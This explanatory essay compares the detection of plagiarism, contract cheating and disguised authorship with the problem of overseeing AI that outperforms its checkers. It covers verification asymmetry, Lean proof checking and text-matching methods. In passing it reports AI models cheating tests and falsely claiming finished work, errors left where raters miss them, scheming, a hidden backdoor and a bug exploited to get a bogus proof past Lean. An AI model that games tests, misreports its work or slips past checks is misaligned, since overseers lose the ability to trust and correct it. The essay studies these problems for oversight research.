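# What the detection of plagiarism, ghostwriting and disguised authorship shows about overseeing more capable AI

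## Why compare catching illicit writing with overseeing AI?

Overseeing an AI system means that people, with or without AI help, judge its work well enough to correct or reject it. This is easy when the work is simple, since anyone can see whether a program has found the bus in a photograph. It becomes hard when the people checking the work could not have produced it. AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets this beside a 2016 definition, which is about how to train AI systems well when human attention is limited.

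In a workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the problem as a graph in which the tasks AI can do get harder as it progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. This affects training as well as checking finished work, because developers train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers and rewarding the system for high ratings. When raters can no longer tell good work from bad, developers end up rewarding whatever looks good to the raters. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour even where people cannot efficiently judge it. Leike hoped to use AI assistants to help people evaluate work, a plan that, like many others of its kind, assumes evaluating work is easier than generating it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus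 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists methods for less capable overseers to control more capable systems as a subject for research, and warns that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

Mathematics already supplies examples. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results from a model it had not yet made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, as saying that one of the proofs would have been "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had produced it. Almost nobody who has to judge such a proof could have written it. The release included complete certificates for 42% of the results, written in Lean, a language in which a computer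 can check a proof step by step. The rest needed expert readers. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider that rate of repair normal at the frontier of mathematics.

In software, the problem is more often the volume of work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, as Bodkin and colleagues note. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes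 too hard for experts to understand. They found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. This is a crude measure, since a reviewer can read closely and comment little, but it fits what the companies' staff describe.

This matters because a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe is to have AI do the safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. People and the current generation of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) study how to align the next generation (make it behave as intended). They then estimate the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which join the work on their own successors.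 Every round depends on somebody telling sound research from unsound. In other sciences, later experiments tend to expose mistakes that reviewers missed, but here, wrongly concluding that the new agents are safe would put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the mistake.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of it. Much of it looks to him like ordinary empirical science, which people have a fair record of judging. The conceptual part worries him more, because the only available check may be for people to think hard about it. He also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who cannot judge a string theory textbook line by line may still have good reason to trust the professors who wrote it.

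### What illicit writing has to offer

Teachers and editors often have to choose between reading a suspicious essay more closely and asking how its author came to write it. Along with forensic linguists and computer scientists, they have dealt for decades with people who produced work to get it past a check.

The cases fall into five kinds. Copying is passing off someone else's text as one's own, whether word for word or reworded. In contract cheating, a student submits work that someone else wrote to order. That work may be entirely new, in which case there is no original to find. A ghostwriter writes text that appears under another person's name, which is normal for a politician's speech but breaks the rules for a doctoral thesis. Disguised authorship means that writers hide their identity or imitate someone else's style, as in an anonymous threat or a forged letter. Undisclosed AI writing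 is text from a language model that a person submits where the rules require the person's own work or a statement that AI helped.

Whether writing is illicit depends on the rules of the setting, so the same page can be legitimate in one place and grounds for expulsion in another.

These cases are useful because the people involved had real reasons to succeed. Students wanted the degree, essay sellers wanted repeat customers, and both could learn what the checkers looked for and change their methods. The checkers also had reason to be accurate, since a false accusation can ruin somebody. There was often a capability gap, meaning that the generator (whoever or whatever produces the work) was better at the task than the person checking it or the person who signed it. Sometimes a confession, a payment record or the discovery of the original later revealed the truth. The detector, which is the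 person or program deciding whether a work has a hidden property such as a paid author, can then be scored fairly.

The famous exposures are a poor guide on their own, however, because they include only the frauds that were caught. Experiments in which the researchers know the truth from the start deserve more weight.

### Who made it, whether it is right, and whether it was meant to mislead

People often merge three questions when they talk about catching bad work. The first is provenance, meaning who or what produced the work, and how. The second is whether the work is correct, and a person or program that decides this is a verifier. The third is whether the generator intended to mislead. Provenance doesn't settle correctness, since a student can buy an essay that is right in every line or honestly write one that is mostly wrong.

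A dispute from August 2026 shows that checking whether work is correct doesn't establish where its ideas came from. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from Astra, then an unreleased model, with a Lean certificate for each. The proofs were correct, but mathematicians soon recognised some of the ideas, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. In another result, about the mathematical objects called groups, the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that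 the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and it later changed that wording.

A computer had settled whether the proofs were correct, and specialists worked out where the ideas came from by comparing the proofs with papers they knew. But the specialists disagreed about intent. Miller saw something deliberate and systematic that pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and blamed the company's publicity. Settling the question would take evidence from outside the proofs, such as drafts, correspondence or a record of what the model had retrieved.

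The October release shows that a mathematical result can be verified with little information about how it was produced. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found that only those ten came with the prompts used. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Its formal statement in Lean takes nine lines. A mathematician who confirms that those nine lines express the intended theorem can rely on the computer to check the proof, without knowing how the model found it.

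The reverse happened in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose authors already had solutions. OpenAI had run its own model and published the attempts, so the source of the proofs was clear, but knowing it didn't help determine which proofs were correct. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, and changed its mind after reading the official commentary and analysis by outside mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct.

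Establishing a text's provenance involves more than deciding whether a human or an AI wrote it. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) separates attribution, which means identifying the kind of source that best explains a text, from authentication, which requires evidence connecting a particular work with a particular person. Whether the writer complied with the permitted conditions is a further question. A student can clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, or can use a permitted grammar tool and remain the author. GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and drafted portions of early versions of Schnell's own paper, while Schnell chose the problem, checked the literature and rewrote most sections. Whether AI wrote that paper depends on which contributions count as writing it.

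With AI systems, intent is the hardest of the three to establish, and a work can mislead without any. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval is enough to cause this. It removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors gather where reviewers are least likely to look. The result may be a persuasive but wrong safety assessment from a system with no hidden objective. They also report cruder cases. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Both models have since had successors. An agent can do this without scheming, as Bowkis and colleagues define it, because an isolated cheat need not serve a longer plan, but the false report is still a problem for anyone who relies on the code.

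### How to score a check

A check can fail by missing illicit or faulty work or by flagging legitimate or correct work. Sensitivity is the share of illicit or faulty works that the check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate or correct works that it wrongly flags. Some studies report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate. To know how far to trust a flag, a teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of illicit or faulty works among all the works examined.

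Schnell works through an example with AI-written essays, and the same arithmetic applies to any kind of illicit work. In the example, 1% of 10,000 essays are illicit, and the detector has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It catches 95 of the 100 illicit essays but also flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. A teacher who treated every flag as proof would accuse about five innocent students for each guilty one.

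If half the essays are illicit, the same detector catches 4,750 of the 5,000 illicit essays and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 legitimate ones, so 95% of its flags are right. The table also includes a base rate of 10%.

| Base rate | Illicit essays caught | Illicit essays missed | Legitimate essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
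| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% |

As a formula, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is illicit by *s*/*f*, which is 0.95/0.05, or 19, for this detector. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, still well short of even. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half the flags to be right at the same base rate and sensitivity.

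In a classroom, false alarms do the most visible harm. Someone overseeing AI may care more about the misses, because whatever passes the check goes into use. If reviewers with the same error rates checked 10,000 code changes instead of essays, and 1% of the changes were faulty, they would have 590 alarms to investigate and would let five faulty changes through. Whether five is tolerable depends on what those changes do. If half the changes were faulty, 250 would get through, and one in 20 accepted changes would be faulty.

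All of this assumes that the sensitivity is known, but measuring it requires works whose true status the experimenter knows. Researchers usually plant such works, for example by commissioning essays, mixing them with students' own work and counting how many the markers catch. Leike proposed a similar test for AI, in which each evaluator sees, at random, either a real answer or a version with a subtle flaw added, and the experimenter checks whether the evaluator finds the flaw. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the error, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. And any sensitivity measured this way applies only to the works in the test. An adaptive generator, one that changes its output in order to pass, can lower the sensitivity without any change in the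 detector.

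## Is checking work easier than producing it?

Leike's plan to give evaluators AI assistants depends on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". His example is code review. People are poor at finding bugs, which is why so much software has them. But if a second AI system reports that a certain input makes a certain line behave in a way the programmer didn't intend, the reviewer only has to look at that line and try that input, which is much easier than finding the bug unaided. With a good enough assistant, a person could supervise the writing of a code base they couldn't have written themselves.

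Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, also uses everyday cases. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and people can choose between smartphones they couldn't build. His most concrete case comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees made the same decision on 77% of papers.

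That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree because the same polish misleads them both. Still, the reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, with about a hundredth of the authors' effort.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, reasons from how people delegate to one another. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegating to AI worthwhile, even if some of it gets through.

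In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and a check that takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank one answer above another. Wei says that other tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, though anyone can propose it in a moment. An answer key or a good set of software tests, prepared in advance, can make later checks quick.

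But a quick check may cover only part of what matters. Any layperson can see whether a website like Instagram works, as Wei notes, but not whether it leaks passwords.

### Problems that are easy to check by definition

Leike also appeals to computer science, where the principle has an exact form. A yes-or-no problem belongs to a class called NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. For example, suppose the question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order will find the factor 89 on the 24th attempt, while someone who is given 89 can check it with a single division.

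As a number grows, factoring it becomes much harder relative to checking its factors. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. Problems that a computer can solve quickly form a class called P, and those whose answers it can check quickly form a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that many problems are easier to check than to solve.

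John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this argument assumes what it is meant to show. NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. So if P and NP differ, that shows only that some of the problems that are easy to check are harder to solve.

He gives an example where checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, since one that prints "hello" will do. But no program can correctly decide whether every program halts. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if the prediction is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts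 about it, so an H that is always right cannot exist.

An obvious objection is that this comparison is lopsided, because it sets writing one program of the programmer's choice against judging every possible program. Judging a single program can be easy, since anyone can see that one that only prints "hello" halts. Wentworth accepts that the difficulty comes from having to handle every input, but he thinks a checker facing an adversary is in that position. Someone writing secure software can stick to methods they understand well, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever code they are given.

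### Refusing what can't be checked

Christiano answers that the checker can reject work that is too hard to check. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can ask for a simpler one. Similarly, Leike would discard any AI-written alignment research that people can't evaluate rigorously.

This is effective against work that looks doubtful but not against flawed work that looks fine, which is what an adaptive generator would try to produce. Wentworth argues that such work is plentiful. He expects only a minute fraction of the ten-page alignment proposals that would convince a given reader to be good, because being good is much more demanding than just being convincing. Christiano replies that the same reasoning would also rule out proposals written by people, and that it leaves out the reader's skill. He grants that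 fooling a reader is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he thinks good work soon becomes the easier way to pass when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are pointing out flaws.

Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that a lack of examples shows little, since people would usually fail to notice such flaws, and he suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure code in the language C. Christiano replied that he had examined entries from a contest for C code that looks harmless but secretly misbehaves, and that a layperson could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He added that software allows a more direct test, because a person who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if no one follows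 the explanation.

So Christiano's argument is more convincing for flaws that somebody reports. It is harder to check that no flaws remain. One working attack proves that code is insecure, but there is generally no comparably short proof that it is secure, and an assistant that reports nothing may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about it. Leike adds that reviewers who suspect code is malicious can't safely run it to find out, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. As an example of a well-hidden flaw, he writes that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the training code.

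Refusing also means rejecting some good work, and the halting problem shows why this is unavoidable. A rule that always gives a verdict and never accepts a program that runs forever must reject some programs that halt, because otherwise it would be the impossible program H. For example, a rule that accepts only programs that have no loops and never call themselves will never accept one that runs forever, but it rejects most useful software. In the terms used for detectors, a checker who refuses everything has perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 100%.

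With AI, rejecting some good work may be acceptable, since asking for another attempt takes only computing power. Leike made this point in a discussion of his essay, arguing that accepting bad proposals matters much more than rejecting good ones. But asking again is safe only if the check is very good. Suppose that 1% of a system's attempts are sound, and that the checker accepts half of the sound ones and only 1% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 50 sound ones and 99 unsound ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted work is bad. More attempts also won't help where the useful work has no easily checked form. Leike doubts that unaided people can reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals, and is betting on people with AI assistance.

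### Effort, ability and information

Some of this disagreement is about the word "easier". A checker can have an advantage in effort (checking takes less time and money than producing), in ability (the checker is more skilled at the task) or in information (the checker knows more about the particular piece of work). Often the checker has one of these advantages and the producer has another.

| What someone has to judge | Who has the advantage in effort? | In ability? | In information? |
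|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two primes are the factors of a huge number | Checker | Neither, since the check is one multiplication | Neither, since everything is in view |
| Who won a football match | Spectator | Player | Neither |
| Whether a smartphone is well made | Buyer | Maker | Maker |
| Whether an essay full of invented facts is accurate | Writer | Expert checker | Writer |
| Whether a student wrote an essay | Depends on the evidence | Usually the teacher | Student |

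The last case matters most for illicit writing. A teacher may know far more about the subject than the student and the hired writer combined, and may read the essay in a few minutes, but neither advantage is enough to establish who wrote it.

Wentworth's later argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), also centres on information. He expects that in-depth research into an ordinary item in his house, such as his fridge, keyboard or water bottle, would usually reveal flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Leike reports the same pattern in nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because customers would need laboratory equipment to check.

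In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. Even after the product fails, a worker who did their best on one connector may be unable to tell whether that connector caused the failure. More skill wouldn't settle the question without an expensive investigation to gather the missing facts.

None of this strictly contradicts Leike. A buyer who misses the flaws in a fridge would do far worse at building one. But checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard to do well, and someone overseeing AI needs checks reliable enough to act on. Researchers have measured a generation-verification gap in language models, which is the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. A model that is better at recognising correct answers than producing them may still recognise them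 badly.

AI also changes how reviewing and writing compare in effort. Leike's figures, 12 hours of reviewing against 1,000 hours of writing, are for human reviewers and human authors. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, points out that an AI system can draft fifty papers in the time it takes someone to read one carefully. Reviewing then takes longer than writing, even though it's no harder than before.

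### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is unusually well suited to checking. When Lean checks a proof, a small program called the kernel applies fixed logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before. The kernel can be simple because it doesn't have to find a proof or understand why one works. It applies the same rules to a student's exercise and to a proof from a system far more capable than any mathematician.

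The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much effort this can save. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians checked it intensively, and after two months one reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, eventually with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how, in 2026, dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean version of a simplified form of that proof in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

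No person had to read the agents' Lean code to know that the theorem holds. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents sometimes proposed false intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. If they had missed a false one, it would have wasted effort but not corrupted the result, because Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

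The second large example also tested the work of human experts. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalized the proof in Lean in 24 days, using 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors they found in the published record were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were noteworthy enough to need resolving. The most substantial concerned a major supporting result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the error by proving that theorem another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026). The classification proved correct, but some gaps in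 its argument had remained despite decades of expert attention.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, as with the nine-line statement about the zeta function. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can give the name of the Riemann hypothesis to an unrelated statement, or redefine the whole numbers so that a different statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and make the human responsible for it.

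That check is harder for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers and arithmetic, and Anthropic used a program called comparator to confirm that its statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states it formally in a few lines, but those lines rely on definitions of each family of groups and of 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family. If one of those definitions mistakenly included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would still accept it.

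*The Lean Language Reference* describes a procedure for high-risk cases, which it says include "unaligned AI". A trusted person writes a file that states the theorem but leaves the proof blank, and people confirm that the statement and everything it depends on have the intended meaning. The other party, who may be malicious, then submits a proof, and a tool called comparator checks it against the original file. Proof tools can have bugs, so a careful reader also looks at which axioms a proof uses and runs independent checkers. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits exploited a bug outside the kernel to get a bogus proof past Lean, but an extra axiom revealed the problem.

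The procedure moves human effort from the proof to the statement, which saves a lot of work when the statement is one line but may save little otherwise. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app and getting back a large chunk of C code. He argues that specifying formally what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing it, and he often doesn't know exactly what he wants. Nobody has yet expressed a claim such as "this AI agent is not scheming" in a form that a kernel could check.

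## Why is copied text easy to find, and what escapes?

Of all the kinds of illicit writing, word-for-word copying comes closest to something a computer can prove. A program can find a copied passage by following fixed rules, without understanding the text, and anyone can confirm the result by reading the two passages side by side. This works even if the writer is more capable than the teacher, but only if the program has access to the source and the copyist kept the wording.

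### How winnowing finds a shared passage

Checking whether two whole files are identical is trivial. It is harder to find one copied paragraph in an essay when it could have come from any of millions of documents, because comparing the essay with each of them in full would take too long. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, described a method that stores a small set of fingerprints for each document and compares only those. It has five steps:

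1. Remove whatever shouldn't affect a match. In prose, this means spaces, punctuation and capital letters. In computer code, it also means replacing every variable name with the same symbol, so that renaming variables doesn't hide the copying.
2. Cut what remains into overlapping strings of *k* characters, with a new string starting at every character.
3. Turn each string into a number, called a hash. The same string always gives the same hash, and two different strings almost never do.
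4. Look at the hashes through a sliding window, *w* at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. If there is a tie, keep the one furthest to the right.
5. Look up the kept hashes in an index, which lists every document and position where each one occurs.

The paper's example is a line from a 1963 song, "A do run run run, a do run run", with *k* = 5 and *w* = 4. Without spaces and punctuation it becomes *adorunrunrunadorunrun*, which has 21 letters and so contains 17 five-letter strings (*adoru*, *dorun*, *orunr* and so on). Suppose the first twelve strings have the hashes 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67 and 39. The last five strings are the same as the first five, so they have the same hashes. The 17 hashes form 14 windows of four.

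| Windows | Hashes in the first of these windows | Hash kept | String it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | *runru* (4th string) |
| 4–5 | 17, 98, 50, 17 | 17 (the one on the right) | *runru* (7th string) |
| 6–9 | 50, 17, 98, 8 | 8 | *nruna* (9th string) |
| 10–12 | 88, 67, 39, 77 | 39 | *nador* (12th string) |
| 13–14 | 77, 74, 42, 17 | 17 | *runru* (16th string) |

Suppose another writer copies only the letters *adorunru* into a different text. Those eight letters contain four five-letter strings, with the hashes 77, 74, 42 and 17, which fill one window. The smallest hash is 17 whatever text comes before or after, so the program keeps 17 for the second text as well, and the index leads back to the song.

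This works for any *k* and *w*. A run of *w* + *k* − 1 characters contains exactly *w* strings of length *k*, enough to fill a window. The program chooses a hash based only on what is in the window, so it chooses the same one in both documents. It therefore always finds a shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which is eight in the example. It may miss a run of seven, because every window then includes at least one hash from the surrounding text, and that hash may be the smallest. It ignores runs shorter than *k*, which stops it from reporting every common word.

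Simpler rules for choosing fingerprints don't give this guarantee. If a program kept every 50th hash, adding one character at the start of a document would shift all the later ones and change the whole set of fingerprints. It could instead keep only the hashes divisible by 50, but these can be far apart. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint.

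Winnowing also needs little storage. Two neighbouring windows together cover *w* + 1 hashes. If the smallest of these lies between the two ends, both windows keep it. The second window therefore adds a new fingerprint only when the smallest hash is at one of the ends, which for random hashes happens with probability 2/(*w* + 1). With *w* = 100 that is 1.98%, and on the web pages the program kept 1.99% of the hashes. With *k* = 50, it was certain to find any shared run of 149 characters.

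One of the three researchers had run MOSS, a service used mainly to check programming assignments, since 1997, and it later adopted winnowing. By 2003 it had several thousand users. None had reported a false match caused by two different strings having the same hash, and every reported miss came from a software bug or a user's misunderstanding. This evidence comes from users' reports rather than a controlled test, but it matches what the mathematics predicts.

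The guarantee covers only shared strings, which don't prove plagiarism, since students may all have used code that their instructor gave them. MOSS therefore fingerprints the instructor's code too and discards any match with it. A copyist can also escape detection by editing the text. With *k* = 50, changing roughly one word in ten is enough to leave no shared run of 50 letters, so the program finds nothing.

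### Why a match is strong evidence

A long match leads to a source that exists independently of the accusation. The source usually has a date, which helps show who copied from whom, and a teacher can present it to the student or a disciplinary panel, so nobody has to trust the software. The source is a reference, meaning something outside the examined work to compare it with. Like the factors of a large number, it may be very hard to find but is quick to check.

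Short matches are much weaker evidence of copying than long ones. Stapleton (2012), in *Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software*, searched the web for the ten-word phrase "the purpose of this study is to explore whether the" and found 151,000 exact matches. Even a large amount of matching text can be innocent. Stapleton's institute in Hong Kong expelled a student for repeated plagiarism after Turnitin, a widely used commercial text-matching service, matched 38% of an essay to several websites. Another student's essay had a higher percentage, but much of the matching text was material the assignment required the student to include and analyse.

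So a program can find the matching text, but a person has to decide whether it broke the rules, as Turnitin's own manual tells instructors. The person also needs to see the passages, because a percentage alone would have made the second student look guiltier than the first.

### Did text matching reduce copying?

Stapleton compared essays from two similar classes of 22 postgraduates, one with a deadline before the institute introduced Turnitin and the other with a deadline after. The first class knew nothing about Turnitin, while the second had a half-hour tutorial on what it could detect. On average, Turnitin matched 12.1% of the text in the first class's essays and 4.1% in the second's. Stapleton then read the matches and judged that 4.8% of the text in the first class was deliberate plagiarism, against 0.2% in the second. Careless citation differed less (3.6% against 2.2%), and that difference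 could be due to chance.

This is consistent with deterrence, but the classes were small and Stapleton didn't assign students to them at random. Two students in the first class had copied over a quarter of their essays, which raised the class average considerably. Students in the second class could also submit a draft to Turnitin and then revise it. Some may therefore have copied less while others disguised their copying better, and either would lower Turnitin's percentage.

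Other studies found a weaker deterrent effect. Stapleton describes a New Zealand study by Walker (2010) of more than 500 students who knew that Turnitin would check their work. Almost a third still plagiarised in their first assignment, and only a third of those stopped after the lecturer told them in writing that he had caught them. Robert Youmans, a psychologist at California State University, found that students who knew about the check were just as likely to plagiarise as those who didn't, according to Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (2012).

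Turnitin's parent company reported a 45% fall in unoriginal content after six years of use. The economist Thomas Dee told Inside Higher Ed that such before-and-after figures are hard to interpret because institutions may adopt the software at the same time as other measures against plagiarism. *Rational Ignorance in Education*, by Dee and Jacob, tested teaching instead in a randomised experiment. Students in half of the participating courses had to complete a tutorial on plagiarism before handing in their papers, and this substantially reduced copying. A follow-up survey suggested that the students had learned what plagiarism was but hadn't become more afraid of getting caught.

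The evidence that text matching deters copying is mixed, but there is better evidence that it finds copying people would otherwise miss. While marking the essays, before running them through Turnitin, Stapleton failed to notice one of the worst cases of deliberate plagiarism.

### Paraphrase and translation

The obvious way for a copyist to avoid detection is to change the words. Foltýnek and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*, measured how well this worked before AI made rewriting easy. They prepared documents in eight languages, some copied directly and others disguised by substituting synonyms, rewriting by hand or translating. They ran these through 15 commercial and academic systems and scored each result from 0 (one sentence or less found) to 5 (all or almost all of the copied text found). The table gives average scores for three of the systems.

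| How the text was copied | Turnitin | Urkund | Akademia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied and pasted | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Synonyms substituted | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Rewritten by hand | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Translated | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Even on direct copying, the systems scored well below 5. The main reason was probably that they lacked the sources, since Turnitin scored 4.9 and Urkund 5.0 on text pasted from Wikipedia, which every system should have. None of the systems found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal, and only one found a Czech thesis publicly available on a university website. An essay written to order has no source for text matching to find.

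Nearly all the systems failed to detect translated plagiarism. The only matches they found were words that are identical in Czech and Slovak and text in the reference lists, which look the same in any language. Akademia did better than the others because it analysed meaning and let the user choose the language of the source, but its database was much smaller.

Language models have since made it possible to rewrite text with very little effort. PAN, a long-running series of competitions for text-analysis software, revived its plagiarism task in 2025 to test how this affects detection. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers took pairs of related scientific papers and had a language model replace paragraphs in one with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. Competitors received both papers and had to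 find the matching passages.

A word-matching program from PAN's 2012 competition found only 8% of the copied text, compared with 35% on the 2012 data. The best method compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It found 82% of the copied text, but only 58% of the text it flagged was copied. False alarms are often to be expected when two papers are about the same subject, because many of their paragraphs have similar meanings.

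The organisers also included papers in which an AI had reworded the author's own paragraphs, which many journals and conferences allow. Two of the embedding methods flagged these paragraphs at a higher rate than the copied ones. The methods also performed poorly under domain shift, a difference in topic, genre or setting between the texts a method was built on and those it is used on. One team's program found 57% of the copied text in the 2025 data but 3% in the 2012 data. The old word-matching program had the best overall score on the 2012 data.

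### Finding the source again

The 2025 task gave competitors the source, which is the hardest thing for a real checker to find. It was also unrealistic because plagiarists rarely start with a genuine paper and insert paragraphs from someone else's. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) adds that marking the exact boundaries of a copied passage means less as the wording moves further from the source.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four related papers into a new one, and competitors had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The best program placed 85% of the true sources among its first ten suggestions and 96% among its first hundred. It searched for one sentence at a time, combining word matching with embeddings.

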